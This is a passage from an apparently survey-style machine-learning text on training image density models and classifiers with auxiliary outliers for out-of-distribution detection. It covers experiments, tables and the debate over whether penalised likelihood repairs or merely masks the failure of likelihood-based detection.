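Density models probably need more outliers than these experiments did. Benchmarks for density models usually treat all of CIFAR-10 as in-distribution, and Liznerski and colleagues found that their networks needed more outliers when the in-distribution data combined many classes. Neither they nor Ruff and colleagues trained a density model, and a flow can in principle satisfy its penalty on 64 images by lowering the density only in tiny regions around them, although data augmentation would make that harder.

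### Why a few photographs can be enough

Ruff and colleagues suggest that a photograph is an unusually informative outlier because it contains structure at many scales, from fine texture to large shapes, and each scale gives the network examples of what in-distribution data do not look like. They tested this by blurring the auxiliary outliers, which removes fine structure first. Even slight blurring sharply lowered AUROC, both with 64 outliers on ImageNet and with 128 on CIFAR-10.

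However, the in-distribution images stayed sharp, so a network could learn to classify every sharp image as in-distribution and then fail on sharp test outliers. This is the shortcut from the noise experiment, and it would cause the same drop whether or not multiscale structure makes photographs informative. Blurring the in-distribution and test images too would help separate the two explanations.

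Results on simpler images were closer to what one would expect. When Liznerski and colleagues trained on single classes of MNIST digits or FashionMNIST clothing, the ordinary classifier needed many outliers to compete, while the number of outliers had little effect on the hypersphere classifier. Outliers also improved detection only slightly on these datasets. On MNIST, AUROC rose from 97.6% without them to 98.4% with the full auxiliary set.

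Random photographs also helped little when the anomalies were subtle. The MVTec-AD dataset contains pictures of manufactured objects such as screws and bottles, and its outliers are defective versions of them. With all of ImageNet-22K as auxiliary data, the hypersphere classifier scored about 70% and the ordinary classifier 66%, while the best method that Liznerski and colleagues cite scored around 99%. Increasing the number of auxiliary photographs had almost no effect, since a network can learn to distinguish screws from unrelated objects without learning to detect a scratched thread.

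### Horses as the only auxiliary outliers

Schmier and colleagues tested narrow auxiliary sets on flows. Their in-distribution data were CIFAR-10's deer images, and their auxiliary set was a mixture of ImageNet and CIFAR-10's horse images. They varied the mixture from ImageNet alone to horses alone, and tested separately on horses and on the other eight classes. They chose deer and horses because their flows had the most trouble with this pair, so the results are for a hard case.

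| Auxiliary set | AUROC on the other eight classes, signed loss | AUROC on the other eight classes, ratio of flows |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| Horses only | 93% | 75.6% |

With only horses as auxiliary data, both methods did worse than an ordinary flow trained without outliers. The signed loss was only slightly worse, but instead of helping, it now hurt performance on every kind of outlier except horses.

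Schmier and colleagues attribute the small loss to the overlap of deer and horses in the feature space. Under the theory of the positive difference, this overlap could also affect the detection of trucks and ships, because the optimal model assigns no density in regions where horses are more common than deer, so deer images there look like outliers. If 4% of the deer images had higher outlier scores than all the test outliers, AUROC would fall by about 4 points, roughly the observed drop.

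The ratio fails for a different reason. A truck resembles neither deer nor horses, so both flows give it a tiny density, and their ratio depends mostly on errors in the tails. Histograms of the scores showed that some of these outliers got lower outlier scores than any deer. Schmier and colleagues had earlier produced the same failure with two Gaussians.

When horses were also the test outliers, adding even a small share of them to ImageNet helped, and AUROC levelled off at about 95% for both methods. With ImageNet alone, the signed loss scored only 70.5% on this pair. Knowing which outliers to expect therefore raised its AUROC by about 25 points, far more than the penalty raised it for most kinds of outlier that the auxiliary set did not target.

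It makes sense to add known outliers to a broad auxiliary set, because reasonable mixtures hardly affected the signed loss on the other eight classes. Using known outliers alone makes the detector worse at detecting other outliers. The scores depended on the mixture in a similar way with Glow trained directly on pixels, although Schmier and colleagues tested fewer mixtures because training took longer.

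These results seem to conflict with an experiment by Ruff and colleagues, in which a single outlier class worked surprisingly well. A classifier trained only to separate cars from beavers was competitive at detecting images other than cars, even though the test outliers included no beavers. But the two studies had different baselines. Ruff and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, and for these even a narrow set of outliers gave a large improvement over earlier methods. The ordinary flow of Schmier and colleagues started from features that already separated most classes, so a narrow set could add little and could reduce accuracy.

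### In-distribution images among the outliers

A large web collection may contain images that the model should accept. In theory, this contamination does not change the optimum of the signed loss as long as some real outliers remain. Schmier and colleagues tested this with horses as the in-distribution class and an auxiliary set that mixed ImageNet with more horse images.

The AUROC of the signed loss stayed nearly constant, and above that of the ordinary flow, with up to 90% horses in the auxiliary set. At 100%, it fell to about 50%, as it must when the two sources are identical. At the lower shares, sampling noise in the minibatches did not hide the small difference between the sources.

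The ratio of two flows became steadily worse as the share of horses grew. An exact ratio would not have. If a share $\mu$ of the auxiliary set is ImageNet, with density $q$, and the rest is in-distribution data, with density $p$, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{p}{(1-\mu)\,p + \mu\, q} = \frac{1}{(1-\mu) + \mu\, q/p}.$$

This still rises whenever $p/q$ does, so the ranking stays the same, but differences among typical in-distribution images shrink. For two images with $p/q$ equal to 10 and 1,000, the log ratios differ by 4.6 nats without contamination but by only 0.011 nats when $\mu = 0.1$. Small errors in two separately trained flows can easily hide such a difference. A single flow trained on both sources avoids that problem.

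A broad auxiliary set therefore needs little cleaning when used with the equally weighted signed loss. The experiment covered one class at a time and did not test the margin or logistic loss. It also cannot show the effect of uneven contamination. For example, if a web collection contained many brown horses and no white ones, the penalty would fall mainly on the brown ones.

### How close the auxiliary outliers should be

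Auxiliary outliers can help even when they look nothing like the test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on the house numbers of SVHN and exposed it to Tiny Images, a set of photographs of natural scenes and objects. Its FPR95 fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on emojis and from 6.4% to 0.1% on letters, many of them photographed in streets. In preliminary tests on MNIST digits, exposure to the same photographs raised AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%. For a film review classifier, replacing Wikipedia text from WikiText-2 with books from Project Gutenberg changed the average AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

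Apart from the review classifier, these detectors were already good before exposure. House numbers and digits are also narrow classes of image, so a detector can learn that everything without a digit is an outlier more easily than it can learn that everything outside the varied contents of CIFAR-10 is one. In a 2025 test, exposure did not help a CIFAR-10 classifier detect MNIST digits.

Using outliers close to the in-distribution data has a clearer benefit, because it removes shortcuts. Hendrycks and colleagues improved their language models by making the outlier text resemble the in-distribution text. Schirrmeister and colleagues tested a likelihood ratio on magnetic resonance scans and found that a reference model trained on scans worked better than one trained on Tiny Images.

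The closest outliers are not always the best. Hendrycks and colleagues tried hard example mining, which gives more weight to the outliers that are hardest for the model. This improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly weakened detection of noise and other inputs without plausible local statistics. They do not name the model for this test.

The margin and logistic losses for density models have a similar effect, since they give little or no weight to outliers that already have a low likelihood. It is unclear whether they have the same drawback. The penalised PixelCNN++ detected Rademacher noise poorly, but the weighting may not be the cause, because an auxiliary set of photographs probably contains nothing like that noise.

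When there is only one outlier, closeness to the in-distribution data can be harmful. In the search by Liznerski and colleagues, images with colours like those of the in-distribution class appeared more often among the worst outliers. The best outliers for the hypersphere classifier looked much alike, and for ships, for example, they were all brownish outdoor photographs. Liznerski and colleagues suggest that the most useful outliers are those the network would not already treat as anomalous. A near outlier may also make the network reject some in-distribution images, and with a single example, nothing corrects the mistake.

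### What counts as an unseen outlier

These experiments use "unseen" in several senses. Hendrycks and colleagues removed from Tiny Images every picture that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. This prevents a model from training on its test images. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of Tiny Images, so the millions of remaining images still include other pictures of dogs, trucks and trees, gathered from the web and shrunk in the same way.

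CIFAR-100 therefore contains new images but hardly a new kind of outlier for a model exposed to Tiny Images. The same holds for the single-class tests on CIFAR-10. Removing the CIFAR images from Tiny Images cannot ensure that no examples of the test classes remain, although Ruff and colleagues write that their auxiliary data contain none. Their test with beavers does exclude the test classes, since CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes. Their ImageNet test also removes whole classes, though closely related ones may remain in the larger collection.

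Overlap between the auxiliary and test data does not always make detection easy. After exposure to Tiny Images, PixelCNN++ still did worse at detecting CIFAR-100 than SVHN. Schmier and colleagues used ImageNet as the auxiliary set, which they say contains all the CIFAR classes. The set therefore already included horses, but the flow trained on deer detected them poorly until they added CIFAR-10's own horse images.

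A low share of horses in ImageNet may explain this. Suppose one ImageNet image in a thousand shows a horse, and these horses look like the ones in the test. The bound for auxiliary sources that cover the test outliers then guarantees that a detector misses at most 10% of the horses only if it misses at most 0.01% of ImageNet. An error that small hardly affects the average loss. ImageNet horses also differ from CIFAR-10 horses in resolution and framing, which further reduces the overlap.

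The feature extractor adds another kind of overlap, because MoCo was also trained on ImageNet. The flows of Schmier and colleagues therefore used features from a network that had already processed images from the test classes. The ordinary flow and the nearest-neighbour detector used the same features, so comparing them with the penalised flow is fair. But the high scores of all three are weak evidence of how they would perform on kinds of image that are missing from ImageNet.

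The tests on faces separate the two sources better, because ImageNet has no close-up portraits. Schmier and colleagues attribute the small gain on faces to this lack of overlap. Nearly all of the gain came from the task on which the ordinary flow had scored 75.8%. The published tables label the two tasks inconsistently, but the penalty most likely raised that score to 83.8% and the other only from 86.7% to 87.1%. Lack of overlap cannot fully explain the small gain, since the same auxiliary set gave a gain of 25 points on house numbers, which are also far from typical ImageNet subjects.

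Broader pretraining makes it even harder to say what a network has not seen. CLIP is a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to match each image with its text. Liznerski and colleagues used it as a detector without further training. They compared how well an image matches "a photo of a [familiar class]" with how well it matches "a photo of something".

| In-distribution classes | Classifier trained from scratch with outliers | CLIP, no further training | CLIP fine-tuned with outliers |
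|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 97.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Textures | 73.3% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 59.0% | 96.0% |

Given the name of the familiar class but no auxiliary outliers, CLIP beat the classifier trained with outliers on every dataset here except MNIST. Pretraining may therefore provide much of what a model would learn about ordinary photographs from an auxiliary set. Fine-tuning with outliers helped most on MNIST, where CLIP alone performed close to chance.

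Liznerski and colleagues warn that scores from pretrained networks may be misleading because the pretraining data might include the test classes or even the test images. They also point out that when CLIP's developers removed data overlapping with their test sets, average performance hardly changed. But those tests measured classification, and removing duplicate images leaves other pictures of the same classes in the data.

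A stricter test of the penalty would remove whole categories from both the auxiliary set and the pretraining data, then use those categories as test outliers. It would also process all images the same way, so that a model could not identify an image's source from how it was shrunk or compressed.

Such a test would need a replacement for 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew in 2020 because it contained offensive images and labels. The main results for PixelCNN++, penalised Glow and the energy margin loss depend on this dataset, so repeating them exactly now requires an old copy. Liznerski and colleagues still reported results with it in 2022. The findings on size suggest that a much smaller set could replace it for classifiers. It would be harder to find a set that resembles CIFAR as closely, and models trained with a less similar one might score lower for that reason alone.

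### Outliers altered to avoid detection

The test outliers in these experiments are images that nobody has altered to deceive the detector. Someone who can compute the outlier score could change an outlier's pixels in small steps, each chosen to make the image score as less of an outlier. Training with an auxiliary set of unaltered images does not directly penalise these altered images.

The limit on how fast the log-likelihood can change lets a penalty affect nearby images, and it also determines how much protection the penalty gives. Suppose an outlier's log-likelihood is $m$ nats below the detection threshold and can change by at most $K$ nats per unit of distance. An alteration must then have a size of at least $m/K$ to get the outlier past the detector. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image by 0.01 moves the image by 0.55 units. This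 change is barely visible, but if $K$ is 4,000, it could alter the log-likelihood by as much as 2,200 nats.

Flows do seem to be this sensitive in some directions. In Kim and Yoon's experiment, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 was enough to make SVHN less likely than CIFAR-10, when it had been more likely before. An attacker, who wants to raise the likelihood instead, could do so by slightly smoothing a grainy outlier, because smooth images tend to get high likelihoods.

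A possible defence is to alter the auxiliary outliers during training as well. For each outlier, the training procedure searches a small neighbourhood for the version with the highest likelihood and penalises that version. This lowers the likelihood of the whole neighbourhood if the search is good enough, but it requires several extra passes through the model at every training step. It also protects only the neighbourhoods of the auxiliary outliers, so detecting altered images of other kinds still depends on how the model generalises.

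## Experiments that test whether the likelihood itself is repaired

A high AUROC does not show that the penalty has repaired the likelihood, because a model can achieve it merely by telling two chosen datasets apart. The model's likelihood may or may not also rank outliers correctly when they differ from the auxiliary ones, and the model may or may not still describe the in-distribution data as accurately as an ordinary model.

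Training a flow to separate two named datasets shows whether it can tell them apart. The likelihoods it assigns to a third dataset, and the images to which it assigns the highest likelihood, test how it ranks images. Samples from the model and bits per dimension on held-out in-distribution images test how well it describes the data.

### Separating two chosen datasets

Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to maximise

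$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{in}}}\sum_{x} \log p(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{out}}}\sum_{x'} \log p(x')\; I[\log p(x') > c],$$

where $x$ comes from the dataset to favour and $x'$ from the dataset to reject. They call this negative training. The indicator $I$ is 1 while an outlier's log-likelihood is above the limit $c$ and 0 once it falls below. This is close to the signed loss with a limit, except that $N_{\text{out}}$ counts only the outliers still above $c$. If 4 of 32 outliers remain above it, each gets eight times the weight it had when all 32 were above.

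For colour images, $c$ was −100,000, which corresponds to at least 47 bits per dimension. A model that assigns equal probability to every possible image needs eight bits per dimension, so the flow had to assign the rejected images far lower probability than this uniform model does.

The experiments used six ordered pairs of datasets for training. The table gives the AUROC on each pair for an ordinary RealNVP trained without the negative term.

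| Likelihood raised on | Likelihood lowered on | AUROC of an ordinary RealNVP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 56.0% |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 67.7% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 10.8% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 99.99% |

Negative training clearly separated the likelihoods in all six cases. Two of the pairs were easy because ordinary training already separates SVHN from CIFAR-10 and MNIST from FashionMNIST in that direction. The pairs with scores of 6.0% and 10.8% are more informative because the penalty had to reverse the order of likelihoods that ordinary training produces.

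The negative training result rules out the explanation that RealNVP fails because it cannot represent a density that is high on photographs of animals and low on house numbers. It can, but ordinary training produces a different density, and the experiment does not explain why. Negative training specifies which images should receive low likelihood, whereas the ordinary objective contains no information about house numbers. Under the ordinary objective, the likelihood of house numbers therefore depends on the flow's inductive bias, which negative training on one dataset may leave unchanged.

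### The likelihood of a third dataset

Kirichenko and colleagues also plotted the likelihoods of a dataset that appeared in neither term. When they trained the flow to give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than celebrity faces, it gave SVHN images about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images. The faces likewise got about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 when SVHN was the outlier dataset in training. They saw similar results with MNIST, FashionMNIST and notMNIST, a set of letters in various typefaces. They conclude that, at least for flows, lowering the likelihood of one outlier dataset does not lower it for all the others.

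The result for SVHN may be slightly better than it sounds, because an ordinary RealNVP assigns much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. Equal likelihoods would mean that the penalty on faces had removed SVHN's advantage without reversing it. But the evidence is a histogram whose axis extends to −100,000, and the ordinary gap between the two datasets, about 2,300 nats for Glow, would be hard to see at that scale. There is no sign of any gain on the faces, since the ordinary flow already scored close to chance on them.

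A broad auxiliary set was much more effective. Kirichenko and colleagues note that PixelCNN++, when trained with the penalty on Tiny Images, consistently gave CIFAR-10 higher likelihood than the other benchmark datasets. Together with the results from the narrow sets of horses, this suggests that how widely the penalty works depends mostly on how broad the auxiliary set is. Altered copies of the in-distribution images seem to be too narrow. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports that methods trained on outliers made by perturbing the input data fail on certain outlier datasets.

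### A classifier in place of the density model

If the penalty mainly trains the model to recognise auxiliary images, an ordinary two-class classifier should do about as well. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet, without class labels, to separate the in-distribution images from 80 Million Tiny Images, and used its predicted probability that an image was in-distribution as the score. The table compares this classifier with Glow trained with the logistic loss. The paper reports the penalised model's full likelihood only for CIFAR-10, so the comparison on CIFAR-100 uses the last-scale scores.

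| In-distribution data, test outliers | Classifier | Penalised Glow, full likelihood | Penalised Glow, last scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 93% | 95.5% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89% | 84.9% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 93% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 73% | not given | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 70% | not given | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 89% | not given | 84.6% |

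The methods performed about equally on average. For CIFAR-10, the classifier scored 91.7% and the full likelihood 91.8%, and for CIFAR-100, the classifier scored 77.3% and the last scale 77.0%. With SVHN as the in-distribution data, the classifier reached 100% on all three outlier datasets. Each density model took two to eight days to train on one GPU, which would be hard to justify on these averages alone.

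The individual scores differ more. The classifier is better at separating the two CIFAR datasets, whose images look alike and whose contents resemble the auxiliary set. Glow is better on SVHN, a more distant outlier, by 11.5 points when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution dataset. Modelling the in-distribution images is not enough to explain this advantage, because an ordinary Glow also models them and its full likelihood fails on SVHN. The advantage may come from the last scale, which detected SVHN well even without the penalty. It is also limited to one kind of outlier, and the classifier results include no measure of how much they vary between training runs.

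A classifier may depend more on good auxiliary data than a ratio of density models does. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to in-distribution images. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, plain likelihood scored 9.5% and the ratio of two density models scored 93.1%. A binary classifier scored 50.8%, no better than guessing. If it was trained on the same noisy copies, it probably learned only to recognise the noise. A classifier with class labels and an extra class for noise scored 92.3%, so the labels seem to have made up for the poor outliers.

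In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues point out that an ideal classifier ranks inputs exactly as the ratio of the exact densities does. In their experiments, classifiers and likelihood ratios from generative models performed similarly, though both did poorly compared with methods that use class labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) replaces the density models with a classifier that estimates their ratio, and reports competitive results.

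Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that the equivalence holds only at the optimum, which training may approach extremely slowly, and that each method can have its own inductive bias. Performance on unseen outliers depends on that bias. A density model therefore gives a different way of generalising from the same auxiliary images than a classifier does, which helped on SVHN and hurt on the CIFAR pairs.

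Even in a flow, there may be better uses for outliers than lowering their likelihood. *FlowCLAS* (2024) uses a flow to find unfamiliar objects in an image. In its ablation, every method of training with outliers improved on training without them, but lowering the outliers' log-likelihood helped less than adding a contrastive loss, which penalises the model for mapping outlier features to the parts of the latent space that normal features usually occupy.

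### What the penalised likelihood responds to

Schirrmeister and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 Glow on 120,000 random pictures from Tiny Images, rather than on a chosen benchmark dataset, and looked at the 12 it rated most likely. Without the penalty, each of these was a single colour. The pictures ranked highest by the likelihood ratio were more sensible and included some birds and planes, but they tended to be simple and bluish. Those ranked highest by the last scale were more varied and harder to interpret.

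After training with the logistic loss, the images ranked highest by each of the three scores mostly resembled CIFAR-10. Those ranked highest by the ratio were also more diverse and less blue. This is the most direct evidence that the penalty changes which images get the highest likelihood, because the constant-colour images were the clearest sign of the failure.

This result does not show how far the change extends, because 12 pictures are only the top hundredth of a percent. The pictures also came from the same collection as the auxiliary outliers, so the penalty had trained the model against pictures of this kind. Tiny Images also contains the CIFAR-10 images. Unless they were removed, a random subset of this size would include about 90 of them, more than enough to fill the top 12. Ranking them there would be correct, but it would reveal little about how the model treats unfamiliar images.

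A search through all possible images would be a harder test. Using an ordinary Glow trained on CIFAR-10, Schirrmeister and colleagues changed an image step by step to raise its likelihood while holding its last-scale code fixed. Fine detail blurred away until only the overall shape was visible. Running the same search on a penalised Glow would show whether its likelihood still rises as an image becomes smoother.

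Glow's three scales offer another test, since the full log-likelihood is the sum of one contribution from each. In the ordinary model, the first two scales scored 7.0% and 13.5% on SVHN, and the last scored 92.9%. The sum scored 8.8% because the contributions from the first two scales vary much more. With the penalty, the sum scored 95.5%.

After training with the outlier penalty, the earlier scales might no longer favour smooth images, which would be a repair. Or they might favour them as before, while another part of the model subtracts a large amount from the log-likelihood of every image it detects as an outlier. Suppose smoothness still gives an SVHN image an advantage of 2,300 nats, but the last scale subtracts 10,000. The detector would work, but the model would still favour any smooth outlier that the last scale failed to detect. Scoring each earlier scale after training would distinguish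 these cases, but the published comparison of losses includes only the full likelihood, the last scale and the ratio.

Such swamping is plausible given how low the penalised likelihoods fell. Some outliers reached a log-likelihood of minus infinity, which Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced with −3,000,000 to compute AUROC. That is about 1,400 bits per dimension, compared with three or four for ordinary photographs.

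### What the penalty costs in density quality

Few studies have measured how well a penalised model still describes its in-distribution data. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) provide the clearest measurement in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They trained PixelCNN++ five times on FashionMNIST by maximum likelihood and five times with an added term that lowered the likelihood of MNIST digits down to a limit.

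| Training | Log-likelihood on held-out FashionMNIST | AUROC on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −1550 ± 6 | 9.7% |
| With the penalty on MNIST | −1562 ± 7 | 100.0% |

The penalty lowered the log-likelihood by about 12 nats per image. FashionMNIST images have 784 pixels, so this adds 0.02 bits per dimension to a baseline of about 2.85. The difference is almost three standard errors, so it is probably real, but it is tiny compared with the change in detection. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the architecture can represent equally good densities without the failure, and that gradient descent on the ordinary objective does not seem to find them.

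This was a favourable case because no item of clothing looks like a digit, and when the two sources do not overlap, the penalty and the likelihood term have the same optimum. Tiny Images and CIFAR-10 do overlap, so the theory predicts that the penalised optimum takes density away from in-distribution images that are common in the auxiliary set. The bits per dimension that Schirrmeister and colleagues publish for CIFAR-10 are all for models trained without the penalty, so they do not show how large this loss of density is.

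An average might also obscure that the penalty affects some images much more than others. Suppose the penalty leaves 99% of the in-distribution test images at 3.4 bits per dimension but raises the other 1% to 47. The average rises only to about 3.8, but the model now assigns an extremely low likelihood to one genuine image in a hundred. Reporting the worst-fitted images alongside the average would help.

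No published study seems to compare samples from the same model before and after penalised training. Even a good fit and good samples could not confirm that the model ranks in-distribution data above outliers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a million in-distribution images that are all equally likely. If 0.01% of the probability is moved from these images and divided equally among 100 outliers, each outlier has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any in-distribution image has left. AUROC falls from 100% to 0%, while the average log-likelihood of the in-distribution data falls by only 0.0001 nats. The samples would look fine too, because only one in 10,000 would be an outlier.

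A model that fits worse can also detect outliers better. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues treated a Glow already trained on CIFAR-10 as the true source, so they knew the exact density. They drew 40,000 samples from it and trained a smaller Glow on these for only 50 epochs. The smaller model needed 3.67 bits per dimension on new samples, against 3.45 for the true density. Yet it detected celebrity faces better, with an AUROC of 98% against 96%, because its errors raised the bits for both kinds of image, but more for the faces. The in-distribution images were samples from the original Glow, so these scores are not comparable with those for real photographs.

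### Repairs that use no outliers

If the failure comes from the inductive bias of image models, changing that bias should help even without training on outliers. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this by inserting a pair of fully connected layers in the middle of each network inside RealNVP's coupling layers. The inserted layers compress the information to $l$ numbers, so the network can no longer copy each hidden pixel from its neighbours.

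The FashionMNIST experiments used $l$ = 100, 50 and 10. All three values gave clothing a higher likelihood than MNIST digits, and the digits became less likely as $l$ shrank, while the likelihood of the clothing stayed the same. With $l = 10$, the layers could no longer predict the hidden pixels of a digit accurately, and some of their outputs for digits looked like clothing. This supports the causal account of the failure better than the pictures of ordinary layers do, because blocking the proposed mechanism changed the ranking. On celebrity faces, the ranking improved, but SVHN images still had slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

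They also changed which pixels each layer can use. Their cycle mask divides the image into four quadrants, and each layer updates one quadrant using only the previous one. Information about a quadrant must pass through several layers before it can help predict that same quadrant. With this mask, the average likelihood was again higher for FashionMNIST than for MNIST, but it remained slightly lower for the faces than for SVHN.

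Schirrmeister and colleagues made a more drastic change by using a fully connected Glow. This raised AUROC on FashionMNIST against MNIST from 15% to 81%, but also increased bits per dimension from 2.9 to 4.8. The penalised PixelCNN++ reached 100% on the same pair with an increase of 0.02 bits, although it had trained on the same kind of outlier used in the test. The fully connected model was also much shallower, with 8 steps per scale instead of 32, and some of its layers kept their random initial values, so removing the convolutions may not explain all of the worse fit.

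This repair seems unlikely to work on colour photographs. The likelihoods from a fully connected Glow trained on CIFAR-10 still had correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 with those from convolutional Glows trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny Images. On grey images, by contrast, the likelihoods from the two fully connected models, one trained on clothing and one on digits, had a correlation of −0.2.

Training the flow on features had a larger effect. Kirichenko and colleagues passed the images through EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and fitted RealNVP to the 1,792 features EfficientNet computed for each image.

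| In-distribution data, test outliers | RealNVP on pixels | RealNVP on features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 6.0% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10, celebrity faces | 56.0% | 99.99% |
| Celebrity faces, SVHN | 6.3% | 99.99% |
| Celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 99.99% |

Having fewer dimensions is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the images themselves have only 3,072 values. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, supports this. It tested a flow that learns its own 128-dimensional representation of CIFAR-10 while fitting a density to it, and found no significant improvement over an ordinary flow. The improvement therefore seems to come from what EfficientNet learned from labelled ImageNet pictures. In that sense the repair uses outside data, but to build the features rather than to penalise the density.

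Likelihoods can also detect outliers without repair when the inputs are already meaningful quantities. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on one class of event from each of two tables of particle physics measurements and used the other class as outliers. AUROC was between 71% and 88%, so the likelihood was usually higher for the training class, though the classes overlapped a lot.

Other groups have reported architectural repairs. Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021), in *InFlow*, added an attention mechanism to a flow and report that it reliably detects outliers, including adversarially altered ones, without training on any. Zhang and colleagues note that the modified layers of both Kirichenko and Schirrmeister improved detection but worsened the likelihoods. On the evidence so far, better features helped most on colour images, while changing only the layers worked best on small grey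 ones.

### Whether the penalty only masks the fault

These results do not rule out the objection that the penalty hides a fault instead of removing it. Zhang and colleagues give the strongest argument for this objection, although they are criticizing scores that try to compensate for the failure. They reason that no number of samples from the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images would include a house number. The true density of house numbers is therefore zero, and an exact model would detect every one. A model that gives them high density must be wrong and should be corrected.

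An opposing view is that the model may be right. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) proposes flagging inputs that fall outside the model's typical set, where nearly all of its samples land, even if the model assigns those inputs high density. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai et al., 2020) also starts from the observation that the typical set and the region of highest density may not coincide, and proposes its own test.

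Zhang and colleagues object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Among long sequences in which each entry is 1 with probability 75%, the sequence of all ones is the most probable, but it is not typical, because typical sequences are about three quarters ones. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, so small size and high probability cannot be the reason to reject the all-ones sequence. In their view, typicality tests do well because image models tend to give some outliers too much density, and rejecting unusually high likelihoods compensates for that error.

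One criticism of the penalty is that it lowers the density around the auxiliary examples without fixing the cause of the error. A user would see excellent scores on the usual benchmarks and have no warning about the kinds of outlier that still get high likelihoods. The experiments with a third dataset fit this criticism when the auxiliary set is narrow, but less well when it is broad, because penalties on Tiny Images and ImageNet improved detection of house numbers and faces.

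Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that density is the wrong score for a detector and that high density on outliers is no paradox. Even a perfectly learned Gaussian gives higher density to outliers that cluster around its centre. Low density is a sensible reason to call a single point unusual, but it does not show whether the point came from a different source.

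The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that, among all tests that wrongly reject a given share of in-distribution inputs, the one based on the likelihood ratio misses the fewest outliers. Using density alone is equivalent to using a likelihood ratio that assumes uniformly distributed outliers, which Bitterwolf and colleagues consider a poor choice for images. Density ranks images as an ideal classifier between in-distribution images and uniform noise would, and there is little reason to expect such a classifier to recognize other photographs as outliers. Zhang and Wischik therefore call the ratio a principled method and "not a mere 'fix'".

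Some work on text takes this view. *FLatS* (2023) argues that detection needs both an in-distribution density and an outlier density, and uses public text such as Wikipedia as auxiliary outliers. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) also describes plain likelihood as a ratio that assumes outliers are uniformly distributed.

A wrong density can detect outliers better than the exact one. Suppose inputs are of three kinds, A, B and C, with in-distribution probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and outlier probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Ranking by the exact in-distribution density puts A first and gives an AUROC of 35.5%. A model with probabilities proportional to the ratio of in-distribution to outlier probability, about 0.11, 0.53 and 0.36, puts A last and scores 65.5%, the best possible. Its average log-likelihood on in-distribution data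 is 0.46 nats lower than the exact density's. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model exists for overlapping sources in general, as long as the ratio has a finite integral, so their own result is part of the reply to the charge.

They also show that even an exact density can be useless. If we draw points from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two signs differ, all the points end up in two of the four quadrants. Their distances from the centre stay the same, so their densities do too, and a density score cannot separate them from the original points.

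The main question is therefore whether the in-distribution data and the outliers overlap. Zhang and colleagues consider separation more plausible for CIFAR-10 and SVHN but acknowledge that nobody can test it.

The reply has two gaps as a defense of the penalty. First, the Neyman–Pearson lemma supports the ratio, but a model trained with the signed loss estimates the positive difference, which can rank images differently. Second, the lemma guarantees that the ratio is optimal only for outliers from the source in the denominator. Zhang and Wischik therefore answer the complaint that the density is unfaithful, but they leave open how well a stand-in source works for other outliers, and so whether the detector will fail on outliers unlike the auxiliary ones.

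Schmier and colleagues openly accept an unfaithful density, since they want an outlier score and say they don't need samples. But they also defend generative models with Richard Feynman's remark that he did not understand what he could not create, arguing that a model must capture everything relevant about the data to generate it. A penalised flow no longer has to do that for in-distribution data that the auxiliary set also contains, so the argument supports the penalty less well than it supports ordinary density models.

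How much it matters that the density is no longer faithful depends on what else the model is used for. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to flag outliers, as long as the model still ranks inputs correctly when the outliers are far from the auxiliary set. Someone who also wants to compress or generate images can train an ordinary model and detect outliers using the ratio of its likelihood to that of a separate reference model. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, that ratio scored 93.9% without changing the in-distribution density.

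## Reports from applied settings

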